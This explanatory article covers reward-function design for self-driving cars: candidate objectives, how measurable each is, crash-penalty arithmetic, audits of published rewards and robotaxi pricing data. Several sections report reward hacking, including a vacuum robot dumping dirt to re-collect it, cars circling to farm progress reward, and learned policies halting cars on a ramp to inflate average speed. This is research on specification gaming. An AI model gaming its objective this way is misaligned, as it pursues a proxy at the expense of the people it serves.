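# Specifying a complete reward function for self-driving cars: candidate objectives and how well each can be measured

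## What a reward function for a car is and what a complete one would need

A self-driving car has to choose how to steer, brake and accelerate many times a second. One way to build the software that chooses is to score every moment of a drive, high for good driving and low for bad, and have a computer search for the way of driving with the highest total. This scoring formula is called a reward function. Engineers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. They also use them in motion planning, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, where a program compares possible paths for the next few seconds and takes the best. In both cases, the formula stands in for the wishes of the people the car carries, serves or endangers. Whoever writes it has to decide what those wishes are and which of them a car can measure.

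### How the score works

A policy is the rule by which the car chooses its next action from what it perceives. Following a policy from the start of a drive to the end produces a trajectory, which is everything that happens along the way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the arithmetic that connects the two. At each step the reward function R takes in the situation before the action (s), the action itself (a) and the situation that follows, and gives a number. The return G of a trajectory τ with n steps is the sum of those numbers:

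G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The same policy produces different trajectories on different days, because lights and other drivers vary, so a learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return over many drives. Roughly speaking, it alternates between estimating the current policy's average return and changing the policy to increase it. Planning engineers usually talk about cost instead, which is reward with the sign reversed, so a crash with a cost of 55 has a reward of −55.

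Suppose a car is set a 10 km trip that should take 20 minutes, and it either arrives, crashes halfway, or stays parked. If the reward function gives one point for each kilometre of progress and subtracts 55 for a crash, arriving earns 10, crashing halfway earns 5 − 55 = −50, and staying parked earns 0. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives these three outcomes the same values, which rank them as nearly anyone would.

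If the crash penalty is cut to 3, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than the car gets for not setting out. The algorithm would not flag this as a mistake, since it has only the reward to work with. Knox and colleagues found the same mistake in most of the published reward functions they could test.

Driving research uses longer formulas of the same kind. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (March 2026) adds four terms: distance gained along the lane, speed, a deduction for straying from the lane's centre, and a bonus or penalty when the drive ends in success, a crash or a departure from the road. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for things like speed, lane position and comfort, so bad driving shrinks the reward for moving forward. Its steps last a tenth of a second, so a 20-minute trip has 12,000 of them.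 In the simulations in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), a crash also ends the drive for any car whose collision penalty is high enough. Such a car loses the rewards it would have earned later as well as receiving the penalty. For example, if it crashes at kilometre 5 of a 10-kilometre trip, it gets no points for kilometres 6 to 10.

### What people want from a drive, and which people

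Lists of what a self-driving car's reward function should count predate working robotaxis. Russell and Norvig (1995) used an automated taxi as an example in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their AI textbook, though they admitted that the technology of the time could not produce one. They wanted the taxi to reach the correct destination, minimize fuel use, wear, and trip time or cost, break few traffic laws, disturb other drivers little, and be safe, comfortable and profitable. "Obviously, some of these goals conflict," they added. A later edition of the chapter repeats the list almost word for word.

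Knox and colleagues name eight objectives, an objective being one thing that someone wants from a drive:

- getting closer to the destination
- the time that the trip takes
- crashes
- keeping to traffic law
- fuel use
- wear on the car
- how passengers experience the ride
- effects on the world outside the car

Profit was on the list in 1995 but has since been dropped. The last entry groups together people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that maintains the road, pollution and the climate.

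The list of people whose interests count is even longer. Knox and colleagues mention passengers, buyers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and society as a whole. The weight each deserves can depend on the car's manufacturer, and can change even for a single car when it enters a region with different driving habits.

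The owner, meaning the person or company the car drives for, is only one of these people and may not be on board. On the 10 km trip, a taxi company would benefit from arriving in 17 minutes because the next fare could start sooner. A passenger who gets carsick might prefer 23 smooth minutes. A pedestrian at a crossing wants the car to stop, which slightly delays the other two without benefiting them. A designer can handle some of these differences with separate formulas. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one reward function for passengers who ask for a fast ride and another for those who ask for a comfortable one. The comfort version subtracts the square of the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and gives speed less weight. The traffic-rule term stays the same in both, which seems right because the pedestrian doesn't choose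 the passenger's command.

### What "complete" means

A complete reward function would rank every possible drive as the people concerned would rank it on reflection. Muslimani and colleagues propose a way to measure how close a given function comes. A person picks the better drive in each of several pairs, and the researcher checks whether that drive also has the higher return. Their coefficient runs from 1 (full agreement) to −1 (complete disagreement). With no ties, it is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total number of pairs. The function with the crash penalty of 3 correctly ranks arriving above both crashing and staying parked, but wrongly ranks crashing above staying parked, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or a third.

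A score of 1 covers only the pairs of drives that somebody compared. There are too many possible drives to compare them all, and the pairs most likely to expose a flaw may be ones nobody thought of. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, name driving style and etiquette among the preferences a driving reward has to capture, and these are hard to cover with a few examples.

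Ranking single drives correctly is also not enough. With the penalty of 55, a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, as Muslimani and colleagues calculate. Staying parked returns 0, so the function ranks the car that crashes on one trip in ten higher, and few owners would agree. Because a policy can lead to different trajectories with different probabilities, a complete function also needs the right differences in return between drives. Russell and Norvig make a similar point: a full specification has to settle the trade-off between conflicting goals, such as speed and safety, and weigh uncertain goals by their likelihood.

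A complete reward function for a car would resemble what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this kind of contract as a model for reward design, and notes that economists and lawyers have for decades regarded such contracts as routinely impossible. People cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes too much work, and some outcomes are impossible to observe or verify. One of the paper's examples is a contract to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200, which seems complete but has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Similarly, "Drive me 10 km in 20 minutes" doesn't cover a flooded road or a passenger who falls ill on the way. The paper concludes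 that misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Step-by-step rewards also have a mathematical limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, shows that they can express many tasks but cannot reproduce every ordering of trajectories. For example, a passenger might mind one hard brake about as much as a minute's delay, but mind three as much as missing the appointment. A reward calculated one step at a time gives each brake the same penalty. The designer can fix this case by having the car count earlier brakes, but only after noticing that the count matters.

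### What happens to an objective that nobody includes

Leaving an objective out of the formula gives it a value of zero. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way. They write that such an objective "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The formula in the 10 km example counts only progress and crashes, so a twenty-minute drive earns 10 whether it is smooth or lurches enough to make the passenger sick. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found a consistent pattern of published driving rewards with no comfort term.

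An optimiser may do more than ignore the goods its reward function omits; it may reduce them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which everything a person values draws on the same limited resources, so more of one good means less of another. An optimiser whose objective includes only some of the goods will keep moving resources towards them, and if the process settles, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level. Under further conditions, the person ends up worse off than before the optimiser started. For a car, the scarce resource is often time. Braking gently takes a few seconds longer than braking hard, so a reward function that counts seconds and ignores comfort favours braking as late and as hard as its other terms allow.

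How well this applies to real driving depends on how much the objectives compete. Some don't compete. Smooth driving tends to save fuel, for example, so a car rewarded for saving fuel would also be somewhat more comfortable. The theorem also assumes unlimited optimisation, which no present car achieves. It is a better guide to where problems will appear than to how bad they will be. They will appear wherever an objective left out of the reward function conflicts with one included in it.

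### Goodhart's law and the five tests of measurability

Nobody can write down everything they want, so designers use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for an objective they cannot measure directly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats this as the normal condition of AI systems. The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In its familiar wording, the law says that once people turn a measure into a target, it "ceases to be a good measure".

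*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how pursuing a proxy typically helps at first, because the proxy correlates with the true objective across ordinary behaviour, but does harm past the point where that correlation breaks down. For instance, keeping to the centre of the lane is a fair sign of good driving on most roads, but a car that puts lane position above everything else will not move over for a wobbling cyclist.

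The damage from maximising an imperfect measure depends on how the measure differs from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. Goodhart's law is very weak when the discrepancy follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If extreme discrepancies are more common than in a normal distribution, maximising the measure can work against the goal.

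The outcome a designer wants can be harder to measure than a proxy for it. Russell and Norvig illustrate this in a footnote about a vacuum-cleaning robot. If the robot is scored by the dirt it collects, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The owner wants a clean floor, but judging how clean a floor is takes more trouble than weighing dirt.

For a car, that trouble comes down to five tests. The car must be able to observe the quantity, with its own sensors or through a message that reaches it. The quantity should be frequent, because current algorithms struggle to learn from rare signals. It should also be prompt. Knox and colleagues note that much of the value of a drive lies at its end, which makes it hard to work out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit. It should be attributable to the driving, and not to the weather or the fare.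 And it should be hard to game, so that the car cannot raise the number without improving what the number stands for. Travel time and a passenger's star rating come out very differently:

| Test | Travel time | Star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Observable by the car | Yes, a clock is enough | Only when the passenger leaves one |
| Frequent | At every step | Once per trip at most |
| Prompt | Immediate | Arrives after the drive is over |
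| Attributable to the driving | Partly; queues and red lights add minutes too | Weakly; price, a late pickup or a bad mood can lower it |
| Hard to game | No; speeding shortens it, and a parked car spends no time driving | Harder, though the car could pester passengers for five stars |

A designer using these tests alone would always choose trip time, but trip time can miss how the ride felt to the passenger. Knox and colleagues describe a situation that many passengers will recognise, in which the driver brakes later than they would like and they briefly cannot tell whether the driver has seen the obstacle. The car stops in time and nobody is hurt. The trip takes an ordinary amount of time, and only the passenger can report having been frightened.

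## Travel time and progress to the destination

A car can measure how far it has travelled and how long it has taken without passenger input. Designers turn these measurements into reward in three main ways: scoring progress along the route, deducting reward for each minute that passes, or scoring speed. All three favour much the same driving on an ordinary trip, but their totals over a whole drive differ.

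### From distance and time to reward

Knox and colleagues consider scoring progress as a share of the route. If d₀ is the length of the route at the start, and dₜ is the length still to go at step t, the reward for that step is:

progress at step t = (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / d₀

The paper prints the two terms in the numerator in reverse order, which would give a finished trip −1 instead of the intended 1. On a 10 km trip, a car that goes from 6 km remaining to 5.99 km gets a reward of 0.001. Each step begins at the distance where the previous one ended, so the intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are summed. The total is therefore always 1 for a car that arrives and 0.5 for one that stops at the halfway mark. If a wrong turn lengthens the remaining route from 4 km to 7 km, the car loses 0.3 at once and regains it as it drives the extra 3 km.

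A reward of 1 for completing a trip is the same whether the trip takes 20 minutes or two hours. To favour the shorter trip, a designer can deduct a fixed amount c for every minute, so that a completed trip of T minutes returns 1 − cT. The choice of c sets how much a minute counts relative to arriving. With c at 0.01, a 20-minute trip returns 0.8 and a 17-minute trip returns 0.83.

Other designers reward speed. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, the March 2026 paper with the four-term formula, gives a weight of 1 to the distance gained in each step and a weight of 0.1 to the current speed divided by 80 km/h. If distance is measured in metres, a car that advances 4 metres in one step at 40 km/h gets 4 for progress and 0.05 for speed, before any deductions for drifting off-centre or crashing.

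Speed rewards added up over a whole trip equal the distance driven times a constant, because speed multiplied by time is distance. A car that covers 10 km at 80 km/h collects 0.1 at each step. At 40 km/h it collects half as much per step over twice as many steps, so its total is the same. A car that takes a 12 km route instead collects a fifth more. Discounting, the common practice of shrinking rewards the further off they are, is usually what makes such a formula favour quick trips. The 2026 paper multiplies a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 231 steps away counts for about half. Its simulated drives also have a time limit, so a slow car may run out of time before it arrives.

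### Why designers like these measures

Progress and speed are as observable, frequent and prompt as travel time, since satellite positioning and a map supply them at every step.

Rewarding progress also has an advantage over penalizing elapsed time when a car is learning from scratch, because the reward drops as soon as the car takes a wrong turn. A time penalty deducts the same amount whether the car is driving towards the destination or away from it, so it gives a policy that has never reached the destination no information about which actions were good. On a 20-minute trip with ten deductions per second, the policy can receive 12,000 identical deductions before anything distinguishes a good drive from a bad one.

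Travel time and progress both depend partly on conditions outside the car's control. A closed road, for example, can lengthen the remaining route and produce negative progress however well the car drives. Averaging over many drives removes most of this effect, because queues and closures affect good and bad policies alike. Averaging doesn't help with gaming, since a policy that has found a way to raise its score without driving better will do so on every drive.

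### Stopping halfway, circling and the passenger's errand

Knox and colleagues found a flaw in their own progress formula by comparing two policies. One always drives exactly halfway and stops. The other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The first earns 0.5 every time, and the second earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so their average returns are equal. The researchers write that they would certainly prefer the service that cancels for their own commutes. A passenger whose car never sets off can call another one or stay at home, while a passenger dropped halfway is stranded 5 km from both home and work.

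One fix is to add a bonus for arriving. With a bonus of 1, the policy that cancels half its trips averages 1, while the policy that always stops halfway still averages 0.5. Rewarding only arrival would go too far, because it would treat a car that stops 50 metres short the same as one that never left.

Even with a bonus, the formula must assign a value to every place a drive might end. Knox and colleagues suspect that this value is generally lowest far from both the pickup point and the destination. A passenger left 100 metres from home can walk back, and one left 200 metres from the office can walk the rest of the way. A value that rises linearly from 0 to 1 can't represent that dip in the middle.

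The size of the dip also depends on why the passenger is travelling. In an example from Knox and colleagues, the destination is a drug store. Being dropped off a kilometre away is a nuisance for someone buying a snack but may be serious for someone who urgently needs medication. The map and the distance are the same in both cases, so the car can't use them to tell the two apart. The researchers suggest that passengers could choose to tell the car when arriving matters a great deal. This would help, but the measurement would then depend on passengers' reports instead of being automatic.

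A cruder failure is circling, where a program goes round in circles to collect progress reward repeatedly and never reaches its goal. Knox and colleagues call this loophole common in reinforcement learning. The share-of-route formula prevents it, because a car loses the reward it earned by driving towards the destination when it drives away again. But the formula no longer prevents circling if the designer stops counting movement away from the destination, perhaps to avoid penalising a car for a road closure. On a 10 km trip, a car could then circle a block that takes it 200 metres closer and 200 metres back, earning 0.02 per lap. After 50 laps it would have as much reward as a car that had arrived, and it could keep earning more.

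A car can earn a speed reward by driving in circles, because speed is positive in every direction. The 2026 formula counts progress and speed only when the car is going the right way along the road. This removes the reward for driving against traffic, but a car could still earn it by circling a city block in the correct lanes.

Knox and colleagues saw no blatant case of this in the driving research. They think this is probably because most designers work by trial and error, and a designer who sees a simulated car driving in circles will change the formula before publishing it. This protects against failures that are easy to see in the simulator.

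### Cars that refuse to merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a subtler failure that appeared only when the software became more capable. They used a traffic simulator in which cars from an on-ramp join a busy highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the self-driving cars based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind.

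The researchers' true objective was a short average commute with little acceleration. They trained policies on a proxy that replaced commute time with the vehicles' average speed, which seems equivalent because faster traffic should get people home sooner. They used neural networks of many widths and depths, and scored each policy on both the proxy and the true objective.

Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp instead of merging. Average speed went up because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room. Average commute time also went up, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

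A hypothetical example shows how average speed and average trip time can both rise at once. Suppose ten cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres a second and take 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp instead, the other ten travel at 24 metres a second, and the average speed of the eleven rises to 21.8. Those ten take about 42 seconds each, but if the stopped car waits five minutes before driving its kilometre, the average trip time for all eleven rises to 70 seconds. Waiting longer keeps adding to the stopped car's trip time but doesn't lower the average speed any further, because the car's speed is already zero.

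Past a certain network size, the proxy score suddenly rose and the true score fell, a pattern that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging sensibly and had little warning of this change. In another traffic test, the researchers kept the network size fixed and let the policy set acceleration in finer steps. The proxy score stayed roughly the same while the true score got worse.

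The researchers tried nine proxies in four simulated settings: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of the nine led to worse results on the true objective, four of them through a sudden shift. Three of those sudden shifts were in traffic, including one with a proxy that measured speed only near the merge. The fourth traffic proxy, which penalized acceleration too little, did not lead to worse results.

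For the version that replaced commute time with speed, Pan and colleagues also collected 23 trained policies, of which one of the researchers labelled 7 as problematic and the rest as acceptable. They left out ambiguous policies, so 7 in 23 is not an estimate of how often the failure would occur elsewhere. They used the 23 policies to test whether software could detect the problematic ones by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy. The best of three detectors gave a problematic policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two did little better than guessing.

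The merging experiment was the only setting the researchers tested where the proxy and the true objective were negatively correlated, meaning that drives that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. A designer could have checked for that in advance. In most of the other settings the correlation was strongly positive and some policies still went wrong, so the same check would have been falsely reassuring.

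Later theory supports that second finding. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which deals with AI systems trained on people's preferences and not with traffic, models a flawed reward as a mixture:

reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × a spurious feature

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what people really want. The paper constructs a small example in which training on such a reward lowers true quality, even though the reward seemed to predict it before training. The example proves that this failure is possible, but not that it is common, and it doesn't repeat the merging experiment.

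The danger is limited for a single car. The merging policy went wrong because its score included the speed of other people's cars, and a car scored on its own speed would score higher by leaving the ramp. A company that runs thousands of robotaxis is in a position closer to the simulated controller's. If it scored its fleet on average speed, it could raise that average by declining trips through the city centre.

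### How much of what people want is time?

Any reward function that penalizes travel time needs a weight for each minute, which depends on how much people care about time compared with everything else. If time is only a small part of what people want, a reward function built around it will usually be wrong, even if the car measures travel time accurately.

The largest body of evidence comes from navigation. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from people's choices, to learn what drivers want from a route. They trained their model on about 110 million trips made using Google Maps navigation and tested it on 10 million more. The average drive was 9.7 km long and took 13.3 minutes. For each test trip, they checked whether a formula's top-ranked route exactly matched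 the one the driver took.

The fastest route matched 38.9% of the time. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned reward function reached 49.6%. The paper's reported gain of 15.9% is over the version with penalties, and the gain over travel time alone is about 27%.

Three in five drivers took a route other than the fastest, but this is weak evidence that time is a small part of what people want, because the test required an exact match. The average drive crosses about 100 road segments, and a single different one counts as a miss. The researchers also measured overlap, the road segments that two routes share as a proportion of all the segments in either. On that measure, the fastest route scored 65% and the learned one 72%. Travel time alone therefore achieves most of the overlap of the best formula they found, which also includes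 predicted travel time.

Some of the improvement had little to do with drivers' preferences. In tests on nine cities, the fastest route matched 40.3% of drives, a learned formula using general features such as travel time, distance and road type matched 45.5%, and a neural network with similar information matched 46.3%. Adding a separate adjustable reward for every road segment raised this to 50.3%, partly by correcting mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for instance, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to send drivers through. Many of the drivers were presumably following the app's directions, so their routes would match whatever formula the app was using.

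Travel time matters a great deal in choosing a route. The study can't be used to compare time with safety or comfort, because those depend largely on how the car drives along the route, and the trip records don't include how a ride felt.

### What robotaxi riders accept

Riders' choices between ride services reflect a wider set of preferences, because the services differ in who or what is driving. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, analysed nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026. The fares below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), and the waits from The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. The last two columns add the cost of waiting, using the range of 15 to 40 cents a minute that *Timing, Entry, and Revenue in Clock-Based Platform Markets* (2026) gives as typical for riders.

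| Service | Average fare | Average wait | Fare plus wait at 15 cents a minute | Fare plus wait at 40 cents a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $8.17 | 15.3 min | $10.47 | $14.29 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.14 min | $16.24 | $17.53 |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.15 min | $17.94 | $18.73 |
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.74 min | $20.55 | $21.99 |

On these averages, Waymo costs more than Uber and Lyft and takes longer to arrive, so it would not be the best choice at any value per minute for someone who cared only about money and waiting. Tesla is cheapest at both values, but it had only about 156 cars to Waymo's 1,000 or so, carried a human safety monitor in each, and was probably subsidising its fares, according to Axios.

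People choose Waymo anyway. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, reports the data company YipitData's estimate that robotaxis take 15% of ride spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, a monthly record of about 51,000 a day.

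Novelty, rather than better driving, could explain some of riders' preference for robotaxis and their willingness to pay more for them. In June 2025 Obi reported that 70% of riders who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, and that 42.7% of everyone surveyed would pay extra, up to $10 more. But people who try a robotaxi are probably keener on the idea than people who don't, and survey respondents don't have to pay the higher price they agree to. Obi's later study found that people would pay more for the novelty of a robotaxi ride. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, told reporters that price was becoming more important "as the novelty of Waymo fades", according to Digital Today.

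The change in prices is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Between April 2025 and the winter study, the gap between Waymo and Uber shrank from about $4.80 to $2.22, but Waymo's price cut accounts for only about 74 cents of that, and Uber's price rise accounts for the rest. The record number of rides in September counts somewhat against novelty as the whole explanation, since filling 51,000 trips a day would take a very large number of first-time riders.

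There are also more ordinary explanations. Riders may tip a human driver, and a 13% tip on the average Uber fare would eliminate the price difference. The averages also include trips on which Waymo had the nearest car or the lowest fare. Sherwood News reports that Waymo's premium had nearly disappeared on longer trips, and that its waits outside peak hours were often similar to its rivals'. Comparison apps also largely record what companies offer. CleanTechnica (2025) describes the data behind Obi's first study as nearly 90,000 "offer records", which show the price and wait displayed to riders but not whether anyone accepted the offer.

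The prices and wait times that robotaxi services offer can be misleading. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports first rides priced at only a few yuan and later fares nearly twice those of ordinary ride-hailing. A rider who takes the cheap first trip shows only a preference for cheap trips. The researchers also came to doubt the estimated wait times and wondered whether optimistic estimates were a form of marketing.

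In June, Waymo launched an invitation-only membership that gives its most frequent riders priority pickups and 10% of each fare back as credit (Waymo, 2026). It costs $29.99 a month (Popa, 2026). These riders are well past the novelty of a first trip, but the fee may still be a poor measure of what a minute is worth to them. At Waymo's average Bay Area fare, a member who takes about 15 rides a month gets the whole fee back in credit, and so pays nothing for the shorter wait.

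## Avoiding crashes

A reward function that counted only crashes would encourage a car to stay parked, since a parked car can't drive into anything. Rewards for progress and speed give it a reason to move. A milder version of this problem occurs on the road. Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, describes a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could come out at any moment. The safest car would drive slowly enough to stop even for that child, and it would hold up everyone behind it. No human drives that slowly there, because society accepts some "reasonable risk" in exchange for getting around.

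A reward function has to weigh crashes against arriving. If the crash penalty is finite, setting off scores better than staying parked whenever the crash risk is below some threshold. The designer sets this threshold by choosing the penalty, often without working out what the threshold is.

### The crash risk that a penalty accepts

Knox and colleagues work it out by comparing a certainty with a gamble. The certainty is staying parked. The gamble is setting off, which ends in arrival with probability p or in a crash halfway with probability 1 − p. The indifference point is the value of p at which both choices have the same average return:

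G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Solving for p gives:

p = (G(parked) − G(crashes)) / (G(arrives) − G(crashes))

A car that arrives more often than this scores higher by driving, and a car that arrives less often scores higher by staying parked.

It is hard to compare a probability per trip with accident statistics, so the researchers convert it into a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and it also drives half of the trip on which it crashes:

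km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose the 10 km trip returns 100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −900 for crashing. Then p is 900/1,000, or 0.9. The car completes nine trips for each crash and, if it crashes halfway through the tenth on average, drives 9.5 × 10 = 95 km per crash. Someone who commuted both ways in this car would crash about once every working week, but each trip would have the same expected reward as staying parked.

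Human drivers do far better. Mobileye estimates that they drive about 500,000 miles (800,000 km) between failures. To match that, a car on 10 km trips can fail only about once in 80,000 trips, so p/(1 − p) has to be about 80,000. When parking is worth 0, p/(1 − p) is the crash penalty divided by the reward for arriving, so with a reward of 100, the penalty has to be about 8 million.

Even the human crash rate depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, according to Waymo, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The first rate is about one crash per 850,000 km, close to Mobileye's figure. The second is the rate an individual driver experiences, about one crash per 490,000 km. A designer who only wanted to match the average driver could therefore use a penalty of about 4.9 million.

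The penalty also determines how much extra risk the car should take to save time. In the table below, arriving is worth 100, parking is worth 0, and each minute saved is worth 1.

| Return for a crash | Distance per crash at the indifference point | Extra crash risk worth taking to save a minute |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 15 km | 1 in 200 |
| −900 | 95 km | 1 in 1,000 |
| −100,000 | about 10,000 km | about 1 in 100,000 |
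| −8,000,000 | about 800,000 km | about 1 in 8 million |

The last column applies no matter how safe the car already is. If a crash scores −900, a car that almost never crashes would still raise its score by squeezing into gaps in traffic, as long as each minute saved added less than one crash per thousand trips.

A high penalty will sometimes keep the car at home, which can be the right decision. Knox and colleagues point out that people also refuse to drive when a collision is likely enough, as in severe weather. If ice raised the risk of crashing on the 10 km trip to 1 in 10,000, a car with the 8 million penalty would stay parked, while one with the 900 penalty would set off.

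### What published reward functions accepted

Knox and colleagues applied both checks to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail, of which 9 gave enough information to estimate the returns. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. A car maximising one of those seven would set off even if it were certain to crash halfway.

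In most of these cases, the reward for the first half of the drive was much larger than the penalty. The reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, gives a car one point per metre and deducts 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage, which the car recovers by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Jianyu Chen and colleagues' 2019 function for a simulated roundabout deducts 10 for a crash but gives up to 5 every tenth of a second, so a car can recover the penalty in about a fifth of a second. A 2020 function by Wang and colleagues deducts 50 for either crashing or running out of time.

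The other two functions did rank crashing below parking, but their indifference points were 0.11 km and 1.02 km per crash. For comparison, the researchers estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American crashes by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. The stricter of the two functions would still rank driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. None of the nine functions required safer driving than the teenager's.

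That stricter function comes from the LeTS-Drive system (Cai and colleagues, 2019). It deducts at least 500 for a crash, and more at higher speeds, but it also deducts a point for every second until the car arrives, so it penalises parking too. On a 40-metre drive, arriving returns about −31, crashing −2,342, and staying parked until a two-minute time limit −120. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, but their final result matches −2,342.) The function's strictness about crashes therefore depends on the time limit as well as the crash penalty. If the limit were one minute, parking would return −60, and driving would score better than parking only if the car averaged more than 3.2 km per crash, instead of 1.02.

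The audit covers simulated research from 2017 to 2020, not the software in today's robotaxis. One of the seven functions that preferred crashing was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. They also had to guess the length and speed of many drives. Better guesses would change the numbers but could hardly close a 2,000-fold gap.

A large crash penalty can prevent a car from learning to drive safely, which is a practical reason to keep the penalty low. Suppose a car that is just learning crashes once every 100 km. If each crash has a reward of −8 million, the car averages about −760,000 per 10 km trip. Even if it becomes a hundred times safer, it still averages about −7,900, while staying parked earns 0. The learning algorithm may therefore settle on never moving. The car would indeed not be safe enough to drive yet, but without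 more driving experience it would never become safe enough.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can get past this stage without permanently changing the objective. They can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, which is a temporary form of reward shaping. A penalty that stays low soon stops working, because one lenient enough to keep a novice driving is too lenient for a better driver. The reply is convincing in principle, but the researchers left it to later work to show that cars can learn this way in practice.

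### Why crashes are hard to learn from

A car can usually detect a crash, and immediately, so crashes do well on two of the five tests of measurability. They do very badly on frequency. A car that crashes once per 800,000 km completes about 80,000 trips of 10 km each between crashes. At 12,000 steps per trip, that is 960 million steps, of which perhaps a few dozen contributed to the crash.

Developers therefore have their software crash in simulators. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* describes how Waymo uses a world model, an AI system that generates realistic scenes, to rehearse events as rare as a tornado or a wandering elephant. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving car safety, told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser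 to the US road safety regulator, objected to companies using simulated data both to build these models and to validate them.

Waabi, another developer, answered with a "realism score" of 99.7% for how closely its software's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. The score is good evidence about ordinary driving but weaker evidence about crashes, which are such a small share of driving that a simulator could get every one wrong and barely lower its score.

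### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Counting crashes on real roads avoids the simulator problem but requires a lot of driving. If a car has a probability F of failing in any given mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. When F is 3/n, this is about 5%. After n miles without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

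In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

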